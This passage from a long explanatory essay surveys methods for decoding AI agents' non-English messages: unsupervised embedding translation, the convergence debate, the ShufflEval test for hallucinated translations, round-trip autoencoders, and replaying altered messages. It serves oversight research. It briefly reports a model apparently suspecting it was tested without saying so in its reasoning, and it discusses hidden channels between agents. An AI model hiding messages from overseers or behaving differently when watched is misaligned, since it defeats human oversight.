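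- **Reconstruction:** An embedding that enters the shared space and returns to its own format must come back unchanged. This rules out a shared space that throws information away.
- **Cycle consistency:** CycleGAN's round-trip check stops the translator from merging different texts, though not from swapping two texts and then swapping them back.
- **Distance preservation:** Two texts must be as similar after translation as before. This rules out most swaps, because a text in the wrong place would have the wrong similarity to many others.

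(The printed formula for the last penalty compares two batches of unrelated texts, which is probably a misprint.)

Requiring the translation to preserve distances narrows the candidates to roughly rotations and reflections, and the adversarial penalty then rules out those that change the overall distribution of the embeddings. If that distribution were exactly symmetric, the method could still choose the wrong translation, but real collections of text are probably too uneven for an exact symmetry.

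In one test, the full system matched 91% of texts correctly. Accuracy fell to zero when Jha and colleagues removed the distance penalty, the cycle penalty or the competing network in the shared space. It also fell to zero when they did not tune the system's settings.

### What the matching scores show

For the main experiment, Jha and colleagues took two non-overlapping sets of a million text snippets from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. One model embedded the first set and another embedded the second. For each test text, the researchers translated the first model's embedding and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real embeddings from the second model was of the same text.

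They also tried a naive baseline that used the first model's embedding without translating it. Three of the five main models (GTE, E5 and Stella) were built on the same earlier network, BERT, and the other two (GTR and Granite) were built on different networks. The table gives the range of correct matches across pairs of models.

| Test texts | Candidates | Different base networks: vec2vec | Different base networks: naive | Both BERT: vec2vec | Both BERT: naive |
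|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% | 0% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% | 0% | 91–100% | 89–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% | 0% | 46–100% | 59–100% |

The BERT pairs are poor evidence for translation, because comparing their embeddings without translating them already worked. The impressive results are for models with different base networks, where this naive baseline never did better than chance and vec2vec matched at least 82% of the Natural Questions texts.

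A translator trained on Wikipedia text did much worse on the medical records. When it translated from GTR to E5, only 1% of matches were correct, although the translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the right embeddings. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.) This can happen because medical records resemble each other, so a translation can be close to the right record's embedding and just as close to thousands of others.

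A standard matching algorithm that Jha and colleagues used for comparison did no better than chance on these records, yet its outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the correct embeddings. We can use this to estimate how similar the records are to each other, though the calculation is not in the paper. If the algorithm's outputs were all close to the average record, two random records have a similarity of about 0.93², or 0.86. If each output was close to a single wrong record, the similarity is about 0.93. Either way, the embedding of a randomly chosen record would have scored higher than the translation's 0.82. The translation did carry some information, since the correct record ranked about 1,400th on average and guessing would put it near 4,100th.

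The method also needs a long log. It matched only 1% of texts when it had a million GTR embeddings but 10,000 from GTE. It matched 81% with 50,000 GTE embeddings and 92% with 500,000, the same share as with a million.

Training was unreliable for models with different base networks. Only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 for a pair of BERT-based models. Jha and colleagues therefore trained several times and kept the best run, but they do not explain how they identified it. Comparing the runs' matching scores would have required the correct answers, which an investigator would not have. An investigator might instead choose the run with the lowest final penalties, but this would work only if low penalties reliably go with correct matches.

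### A simpler method that works better

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the competing networks with a linear map that is close to a rotation:

1. The software subtracts the average embedding from each collection and sorts the texts into 20 clusters.
2. It measures how similar the cluster centres are to each other within each model. It then looks for the matching between the two sets of clusters that makes these similarities agree best. This is the quadratic assignment problem that makes substitution ciphers hard in the worst case, but with 20 clusters an approximate search takes seconds.
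3. It describes every text by its similarity to each matched centre, which makes texts from the two models comparable. It pairs each text from the first model with the average of the 50 texts from the second that have the most similar descriptions. To reduce errors, it combines 30 rounds of clustering and matching.
4. It calculates the rotation that best fits these rough pairs, uses it to find better pairs, and repeats.

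Mini-vec2vec matched 96% to 100% of texts for every pair of models, using about 26,000 texts per model and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. A vec2vec run takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Accuracy improved most between E5 and GTR, from vec2vec's 82% and 84% in the two directions to 96% and 98%. Much of vec2vec's trouble therefore seems to come from its training rather than the embeddings. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) retested both methods and found that mini-vec2vec aligned all its pairs of models almost perfectly on average.

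Dar's translations had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.71, lower than the 0.82 that accompanied 1% accuracy on medical records. But he had subtracted the average embedding, which makes up about 30% to 70% of a typical embedding's length. Leaving it in raises the similarity between any two texts.

Dar had to adjust the method for GTR and GTE, using 30 clusters because the search with 20 often settled on a worse solution. The failure was mild, since the worse solutions still matched about 90% of texts, but someone without the correct answers might not have noticed it.

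In both studies, the two models' training texts came from the same collection. The experiments therefore don't test the situation in which Marchisio and colleagues' French translator failed, where the two sides of the training data came from different sources. Applying a finished translator to medical records doesn't test it either, because that translator had learned from matching collections.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, studied collections that overlapped only partly. Short distances between texts had correlations above 0.8 across text models, but long distances hardly correlated at all. Their method started from 15 to 30 known pairs and used distances to nearby known texts to find more. With 15 pairs, it found over 90% of the matches in a collection of financial questions and answers. Dar's first step depends on longer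 distances, but between cluster centres, which average over many texts and are probably more stable than single embeddings.

### Do vision and language models converge?

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original evidence for convergence between vision and language models came from 1,024 captioned images. For each image, Huh and colleagues listed its ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and compared them with the ten nearest neighbours of its caption in a language model. The lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable.

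Koepke and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger collections. The overlap between the vision and language models' nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% with 1,024 items to 0.8% with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may place a car nearest to the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Two vision models or two language models still shared 35% to 62% of neighbours in the larger collections, so size alone did not eliminate the overlap. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when the number of neighbours compared was set at 1% of the collection. The researchers conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

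Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, had already questioned the measurements. Longer embeddings can look more similar by chance, and so can deeper models if researchers report only the best match among many layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions and measured how much similarity remained. The correction reduced the correlation between language ability and one common measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They propose that models converge on which things are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

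*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) shows how a measure of agreement between language models can mislead. Untrained models scored 0.864, higher than trained ones at 0.612, so some of the apparent agreement must come from the models' shared design and not from anything they learned.

Other researchers dispute how far these criticisms go. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of connections. Increasingly, the models' networks connected the same items, so the similarity seemed to extend beyond small neighbourhoods, but the lengths of the connections matched much less well. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that about 88% of the shared connections join an item to its nearest neighbour. They also argue that the drop Koepke and colleagues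 found comes at least partly from a stricter test, and that Gröger and colleagues' correction can itself remove a trend. They consider it an open question whether distances converge.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to the philosophical claim that agreement between models reflects a single underlying reality. The models may agree only because they share a statistical picture of their data. A decoder needs only those shared statistics, so translation can work even if the philosophical claim is false, but only where the models' data are similar.

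### Matching images and text without pairs

Researchers have tried to use this shared structure in a few experiments. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, took ten kinds of object, such as cats and aeroplanes, and calculated an average embedding for each from images and another from text. They then checked all 3.6 million ways of matching images to names and chose the one for which the distances between image embeddings best agreed with the distances between text embeddings. With the best vision model, this method got 80% of the names right on one set of images and 100% on another.

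The researchers had helped the matching by sorting the images by kind before averaging them. When software sorted the images into clusters without labels, the best combination of models named 51% of images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. For larger tests, Schnaus and colleagues used the true pairing to choose groups of categories whose distances already agreed, but accuracy still fell as they added categories. They write that models cannot yet match arbitrary embeddings, partly because some ideas, such as freedom of speech, have no clear counterpart in images.

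Finding the best matching was also a problem. On one ten-category test, the best possible matching was completely correct, but a faster algorithm, whose matchings were good but not the best, got only 38% right. A decoder that stops at a fairly plausible answer may therefore get most of it wrong.

Jha and colleagues also tested vec2vec on CLIP, the model that Levy and colleagues used to compare translations with photographs. Translating text embeddings into CLIP's space gave between 0% and 35% correct matches, and translating out of it gave between 0% and 72%. The researchers also translated caption embeddings from Granite, a text-only model, into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 photographs that CLIP had embedded. The right photograph was among the top 16 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions too and 0.3% for guessing. The translator was trained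 only on text, but CLIP had learned to connect pictures with words from a huge number of paired examples.

*Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* avoids that help by aligning a vision model and a text model that were trained separately. Without pairs, captions produced images with the right general kinds of objects and scenes, and adding pairs improved the details. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding about broad categories and resembles Levy and colleagues' translations of agent messages, which often got the general subject right but the details wrong.

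### From text models to agent codes

All the text models in these experiments learned from human writing, and their designers wanted them to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings. Two such models are more like two maps of the same city than two unrelated languages. Matching them is still an achievement, but much easier than decoding a system that developed around a different subject.

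Even a perfect translation between embedding spaces produces only more embeddings, so vec2vec would not have revealed what any text meant if neither space had been readable. Jha and colleagues could recover English because they had full access to the second model. They could embed any sentence and check how close it came to a translated embedding, or use software that reconstructs text from known embeddings. In one example, an email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval" came back as "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". For some pairs of models, a language model judged that as many as 80% of reconstructed emails revealed something about the originals, though it was asked only whether they leaked any information at all.

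Agents that send embeddings often send a language model's hidden states, as in Interlat, and these are harder to match between models than the embeddings in these experiments. A hidden state helps a model continue a text, which doesn't require sentences with similar meanings to be close together. Chen and colleagues found that distances matched much less closely across models that had not been trained to compare meanings. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) also warns that similar structure in two models "does not guarantee effective information transfer", because the receiver must be able to use what it gets. An investigator who only wants to read the messages has a somewhat easier task, but would still need to know which part of a hidden state is the message and which part serves only the sender's own computation.

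The same approach would work on a code that agents invented for a task only if further conditions held. The messages would need a geometry, which a symbol such as s13 does not have by itself. A decoder could give each symbol an embedding based on the symbols around it, as software does for words, but six-symbol messages offer little context. Messages with similar meanings would also have to be close together. In Vanderplaetse and colleagues' code for photographs, similar images did not get similar messages, so a map of those messages would not resemble a map of English captions.

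The investigator would also need tens of thousands of messages and a collection of English text about the same topics in roughly the same proportions. If half the agents' messages concerned database errors and the English text rarely mentioned databases, the clusters would not correspond. The best-fitting rotation would still give every message an English neighbour.

Finally, the agents would have to draw distinctions that people also draw. Shared surroundings are sometimes enough for this. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) reports translating embeddings of different people's brain activity by rotation, without paired samples, but those people had similar brains and had looked at the same sort of images. Agents that tell giraffes apart by camera angle see the same photographs as people but categorize them differently. Their messages about two giraffes photographed from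 the same angle could be close together, while the nearest English captions describe a giraffe and a bus.

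## Checking a translation when no correct one is available

A decoder nearly always produces output, even when it has not decoded the message. A hallucinated translation is a fluent translation whose content does not come from the source.

In their paper on evaluating animal translators, Paradise and colleagues print the openings of three English translations of the same Wikipedia article, which was written in Santali, a language of eastern India. The first describes the scripture of an indigenous religion called Sarna and cites the 2011 census. The second describes a railway line in the city of Patna that the British built in 1862. The third describes children who grow up brave by living among wild animals. Readers who don't know Santali would find it very hard to tell which translation is faithful.

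The article is about the railway, as in GPT-5's version. GPT-4's version is about religion and GPT-3.5's is about children. Even GPT-5's version differs from the English Wikipedia article, in which passenger trains ran until 1974 rather than starting that year.

Asking a language model to rate only the English text doesn't reliably show whether a translation is correct. On whole articles, GPT-4o-mini's translations got higher ratings than GPT-5's, and over 94% of both models' translations scored at least 90 out of 100. When Paradise and colleagues compared these highly rated translations with the English articles, many of GPT-4o-mini's scored 0.

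### The shuffle test

A translator that sees a whole article can invent a consistent story. It is much harder to do this one paragraph at a time without seeing the other paragraphs. Goldwasser and colleagues had made this point with their isolated adversaries, who eventually contradict each other. Paradise and colleagues turned it into a test called ShufflEval:

1. Divide the conversation into turns, or the article into paragraphs.
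2. Translate each turn separately, without showing the translator any of the others.
3. Show a judge the translated turns in their true order and in a shuffled order, and ask which reads more naturally.
4. Repeat with other shuffles. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the true order.

Suppose two agents exchange four messages, and a translator translates them as "The login page fails", "In which browser?", "Only in Firefox" and "Then I'll change the cookie setting". There are 23 other ways to order these sentences. Most are clearly worse, such as any that begin with "Only in Firefox". In one that is nearly as good, the second agent offers to change the setting straight after the first message, and only then asks about the browser. If the judge prefers that order to the true one, but prefers the true one to the other 22, the score is 22/23, or about 0.96.

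A hallucinated translation gives the judge no evidence of the true order. When GPT-3.5 translated the Santali article one paragraph at a time, it produced paragraphs on unrelated subjects, including forest fires, a rebellion against the British, a thirsty crow and a man who tricks a tiger. These don't make sense in any order. The judge may still prefer some orders, perhaps those that end with the crow. But if the translator ignores the source, the crow is as likely to appear in the first paragraph as in the last, so the judge prefers the true order only half the time on average. One conversation can score well above or below 0.5 by chance, so the test needs many.

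The argument fails if the translator picks up clues about a paragraph's position. It might detect only that a paragraph opens an encyclopaedia article and generate a suitable opening. The judge would then put that paragraph first, and the score would rise above 0.5 even though the content was false.

### How well the scores matched real quality

Paradise and colleagues tested ShufflEval on languages for which they had English versions to compare. To choose a judge, they first asked fifteen language models to identify the true order of paragraphs in 100 English Wikipedia articles. GPT-3.5 was right 61% of the time and GPT-5 96%, so they chose GPT-5. Some models favoured whichever version came first, so the researchers showed each pair twice, with the positions swapped. They used ten random shuffles per translation.

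In the first experiment, the same fifteen models translated the first six paragraphs of ten articles from each of ten small Wikipedias. In the second, they translated texts in ten languages that GPT-5 had invented for alien species. GPT-5 wrote ten texts in each language, with English translations. Speakers of one language, Sidiku, are swarms of up to 64 stone shards that talk through tremors in the ground. In both experiments, GPT-4 compared every translation with the English version and scored it from 0 to 100.

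The table shows how strongly these scores correlated with ShufflEval.

| Comparison | Wikipedia articles | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Individual translations | 0.54 | not reported |
| Averages for each translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Averages for each language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The averages are impressive, but the lower figure, 0.54, matters more to someone with a single short log. It means that a good score for one text is only moderate evidence that the translation is good. Some of the disagreement arises because Wikipedia articles in different languages are not exact translations of each other. An investigator with thousands of conversations in one code could average over them, but would still have to decide what a score such as 0.7 meant. Paradise and colleagues suggest comparing it with scores for known languages.

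The correlation of 0.96 also comes from models that vary very widely in ability. Telling GPT-3.5 from GPT-5 is easier than choosing between two similar decoders, which is what an investigator would often have to do. Although the Wikipedia articles in the small languages were new, their English versions could be older. A model might have recognised a few names and dates and recalled the rest from the English version.

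Each translator received a description of the invented language and its speakers' culture, 67,000 to 88,000 characters long, with a grammar and vocabulary. The researchers left out two older models that could not process that much text. Because the translators had these descriptions, the experiment tested whether ShufflEval can grade translations about unfamiliar subjects, not whether anyone could decipher such a language. GPT-5 also invented the languages, judged the shuffles and was one of the translators. As the judge, it may have more easily recognized the correct order of texts it had written and followed translations it had phrased itself. Using different models in the three roles would have made the result more convincing.

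### Observation compared with experiment

Paradise and colleagues also prove a theorem about whether researchers need to interact with animals to learn a translator. It applies to any loss between 0 and 1 that researchers can calculate from a translation and their other observations, such as the water temperature. For ShufflEval, the loss is the share of shuffled orders that the judge prefers to the true order.

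Suppose that n experiments would identify the best translator in some family. Let b be the number of bits that each experiment reveals about which translator is best. An experiment that always ruled out half of the remaining candidates would have b = 1, and the researchers expect real ones to reveal less. One observation costs a fraction ε of the price of an experiment, and the observers have a budget c times smaller than the experimenters'. Then, with 99% probability, the observers' translator has a loss at most

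√( εc · (3b/2 + 10/n) )

above that of the experimenters' translator.

In the paper's example, ε is 1/2400 and the observers spend a quarter as much. With b = 1 and many experiments, the gap is at most √(4/2400 × 3/2), or 0.05. The observers would need 600 recordings to replace each experiment, so the 8,719 labelled sperm whale codas would replace about 14, even if each coda counted as a whole conversation. Fourteen experiments at one bit each can only choose among about 16,000 translators, far too few for a serious attempt to translate whale communication. The example therefore supports making many more recordings, but gives little reason to think the existing ones are enough.

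The theorem also compares losses, which are not the same as errors. If two translators have equally low ShufflEval losses but one swaps "left" and "right", scoring more recordings the same way will not distinguish them.

Paradise and colleagues list four kinds of exception, in which experiments may be particularly useful:

- Computation may be the limit, because the theorem assumes that the observers can find the translator with the lowest loss.
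- The distinction may be a fine one. Two calls might differ only in a situation that rarely arises naturally.
- The content may be unlike anything in the recordings.
- The question may be counterfactual, such as what a whale would have done if it had heard a different coda.

The swapped directions are one such fine distinction, and so is much of what a person would want to know about an agent's instructions.

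### Shuffling agents' messages

Agents often follow a fixed routine, which makes the shuffle test too easy to pass. For example, two agents might negotiate by sending an offer, a counter-offer and an acceptance. A translator might recognise these three types of message and invent everything else. It could turn a deal over server time into an offer of 40 crates of oranges, a request for a lower price and an agreement. The judge would almost always choose the true order, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the agents were trading oranges.

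Numbered messages are even easier. If every message starts with its place in the sequence, a translator that understands only the numbers can get a perfect score. Paradise and colleagues mention this flaw and say that anyone who read the translations would notice it. That is probably true if the translator leaves everything else blank, but less likely if it fills the gaps with plausible details.

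A stricter version, which they did not try, would swap messages between conversations. The judge would compare the original negotiation with a copy whose counter-offer had been replaced by one from the same point in a different negotiation. A translator that got only the types of message right would score about 0.5, because its invented goods and prices would fit no better in one version than in the other. To pass, it would have to translate the details that connect one message to the next.

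Other codes make the test too hard to pass. In a referential game, each message describes a new photograph and is unrelated to the one before, so a perfect translation of the log would read equally well in any order and score 0.5, like a hallucination. Paradise and colleagues give a similar example of cows that keep calling "I'm here. Where are you?" A low score can therefore mean that the translation is bad or that the messages are independent, and an investigator who cannot read the code may not know which. The invented details in translations of emergent codes, such as a mouse beside a laptop, would be hard to catch with this test.

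### When both sides are content with a wrong translation

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that millions of fluent translations that stay consistent over time would be a positive sign, but they point out that the prior should already measure fluency and consistency. If a translator was chosen because its output was plausible, that plausibility is not additional evidence that its translations are correct.

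They raise a further puzzle, in which two beings talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. This could happen with the earlier temperature log. Suppose a translator reflects every temperature around 20 degrees and swaps "hot" with "cold" and "warm" with "cool", in both directions. A person complains that the room is 17 degrees and asks the agent to warm it up. The agent reads that the room is 23 degrees and that the person wants it cooled down. It agrees to cool the room to 20, and the person reads that it will warm the room to 20.

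Neither speaker has reason to object until the agent acts and the room gets colder. If they had only discussed last week's weather, they might never have discovered the mistake. The conversation would also pass the shuffle test, because a complaint still comes before a promise to fix it. To catch the error, someone has to compare what was said with what happens in the room.

### Into English and back

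One way to check an English translation of an agent's message is to translate the English back into the code and deliver the result to the receiver. If the receiver still does its job, the English must have preserved what the receiver needed.

But the faulty temperature translator also passes this test, because it undoes its own mistake on the way back. A wrong translator can pass CycleGAN's round-trip check in the same way. The test shows that the information survived in the English, not that an English speaker would understand it correctly. A better test is whether someone who did not learn the translation can act correctly on the English. For a referential game, a person could read the translated message and try to pick the right photograph out of ten.

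*The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) describes a round trip with good safeguards. A language model turns a mathematical expression into a short word problem, and a second step recovers the expression from the words alone. A filter rejects problems that contain mathematical notation, which prevents the model from copying the input. Software then checks whether the recovered expression is exactly equivalent to the original, so B + A is acceptable for A + B. The two steps rely on ordinary English and a few worked examples rather than joint training, which could give words private meanings.

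An accurate round-trip translation is harder to interpret when the two translators are trained together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translates the hidden states of Anthropic's Claude models into English and back. One copy of the model describes a hidden state, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

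Despite the word "unsupervised" in the title, both copies were first trained on hidden states paired with summaries of the text that produced them. This took them to 30% or 40% before the main training began. An investigator decoding an emergent code would have no such summaries.

The researchers worried that the two copies might hide information in the wording, so they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The hidden states were still nearly as easy to rebuild, so the content seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. These checks would not reveal a consistent reversal, though, because a description that calls a cold room hot is still wrong after it is translated into French.

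The descriptions were often wrong about details but more reliable about general themes. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records included the false claim that the text mentioned a particular royal chronicle. During training, rebuilding improved, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to identify the false claims by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually made the hidden state harder to rebuild than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show reliably whether a particular claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true.

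Editing the English gives stronger evidence. Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", and the English description of its hidden state mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, translated both versions back and added the difference to the hidden state. With a strong enough change, the new rhyme appeared about half the time. Another prompt asked for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers earned a reward. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead, the model gave odd numbers more often, and the edit worked better than a random change. This second result is more convincing because the edit changed the model's representation of the reward rather than inserting the answer. A translator that reversed "reward" and "penalty" would have pushed the model toward even numbers.

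### Replaying and altering messages

Researchers can also change the messages and watch how the receiver responds, because a message may contain information that the receiver doesn't use. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent sends a message and then chooses an action. The rewards for each combination of actions changed every round. After training, an agent's messages revealed its next action, and a researcher could easily have translated one as "I'm going to choose the first action".

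The receivers ignored these messages. In 89% of games with two actions each, and 99.9% of games with eight, changing the message had practically no effect on what the other agent did. The researchers then trained new agents whose messages they replaced with random ones before delivery. The link between the sender's message and its action was about as strong as after ordinary training (0.198 compared with 0.202 in the smallest games). The receivers never saw the real messages, so the link could not have developed through being useful to them. The same network produced the action and the message, so information about the action leaked into the message. When separate networks produced them, the link almost disappeared.

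To measure whether a receiver uses a message, Lowe and colleagues hold one game fixed, try every possible message m, and see how the probability of each action a changes:

Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a|m) · log( p(a|m) / p(a) ).

Here p(m) is how often the sender would send m in that game, and p(a) is the receiver's average probability of choosing a. If the receiver acts the same way whichever message it gets, the total is zero.

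They warn against deleting messages or setting them to zero, because a neural network may fail on any input unlike those it trained on, even if the missing message contained nothing useful. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, found a clear case of this in agents that send each other their internal working memory instead of text. On medical exam questions, replacing the message with zeros lowered the receiver's accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, while replacing it with a genuine message about a different question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver's accuracy therefore depended on getting a message of the normal kind, but hardly on which question the message was about.

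Those receivers could often answer the questions alone. For a stricter test, Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four invented facts, such as which nonsense name went with which nonsense word, and asked the receiver about one of them. With the right message, one model answered all 1,500 questions correctly. When the sender's facts were irrelevant to the question, it got 23% to 25% right, about the same as guessing. With a message from another example, about 64% of its answers followed the wrong message. So the same system seemed to communicate perfectly on the task where the receiver needed help, and not at all on the one where it didn't.

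*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) shows that an overall score can hide what messages do. On a set of school maths problems, messages lowered one model's accuracy by only 1 percentage point, but this total combined two opposite effects. A message about a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points compared with no message, and using the right message instead raised it by 5.17 points. A message the receiver wrote to itself worked about as well as one from the other agent, so the content was useful, but there was no sign that it had to come from a second agent.

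Changing one fact gives a more precise test than swapping whole messages. Gazzaev and colleagues changed a fact that only the sender knew and kept everything on the receiver's side the same. In a task where the receiver had to look up a code, a larger model gave the new answer every time, and a smaller one did so 73% of the time in a similar task. They point out that this test shows what a message is about without anyone translating it into sentences.

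Newer studies apply the same method to agents that write ordinary text. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) restarts groups of agents from 959 saved points. At each point, the receiver gets the original message, no message, neutral text with the same number of words, the same message under a different sender's name, or the original message only after committing to an action. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the history of a game fixed and tests seven versions of the latest message, including one that attributes the partner's words to the agent itself. These changes help separate the effect of a message's content from the effects of its sender and timing.

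These methods can be used to test a translation, though not to produce one. In the alien-patient game, a decoder might propose that the "12" in "@L12gA" means 12 seconds. The investigator could find another message that differs only in having "15" there, deliver it instead and see whether the treatment lasts three seconds longer. A message that the sender has actually sent is safer than an invented one, because the receiver may react strangely to an unfamiliar string. If nothing changes, the decoder may be wrong, or the receiver may already know how long to treat the patient. To tell which, the investigator would need to repeat the test where the receiver has no other way of learning the treatment time.

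### Why this is easier with agents than with whales

An investigator with a copy of an agent can return it to the same state and try another message. The agent does not remember the earlier attempts, and a badly chosen message does it no lasting harm. When Zhang and Emu repeated a run with identical settings on a single graphics processor, the output matched bit for bit. The investigator can also intercept a message before the receiver gets it.

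Once a whale has heard a coda, researchers cannot return it to its earlier state and play it a different version. Playback can also do harm. Paradise and colleagues cite a study in which male sperm whales broke off feeding or resting dives and gathered after hearing killer whale calls. In another study they cite, song sparrows that kept hearing predators raised about 40% fewer young.

The theorem about observation and experiment supports recording whales because a recording might cost thousands of times less than a playback experiment. This reason does not apply to a copied agent, because running it once to observe a message costs about as much as running it once with an altered message. With ε = 1 and equal budgets, the bound allows a gap of at least √1.5, or about 1.2, which guarantees nothing because a loss can never exceed 1. Running the agent with an altered message may also reveal more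 than one bit, because the agent can respond in many ways.

Decoding a bare log of messages is the hardest version of the problem, and whoever runs the agents can usually avoid it. They can record what the sender saw and what the receiver did, starting with the first message, and replay any messages they don't understand.

Sometimes the original situation can't be replayed. The agents may belong to someone else, or their owner may have deleted the model and kept only the messages. A saved agent may also have depended on a website or a price that has since changed, so a replay would differ from the original.

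An investigator might build a similar situation and test a similar agent in it, but the agent may notice that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in Claude's hidden states that it suspected a test even when its written reasoning never mentioned one. An exact replay of the original situation avoids most of this problem, since nothing looks different to the agent until the altered message arrives.

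An investigator may also have access to only one of the agents. A company whose agent negotiates with another company's agent can replay its own agent's half of the conversation to find out how that agent responds to each incoming message. The company can't find out this way what information the other agent had when it sent a message, or what it would have sent in a different situation.
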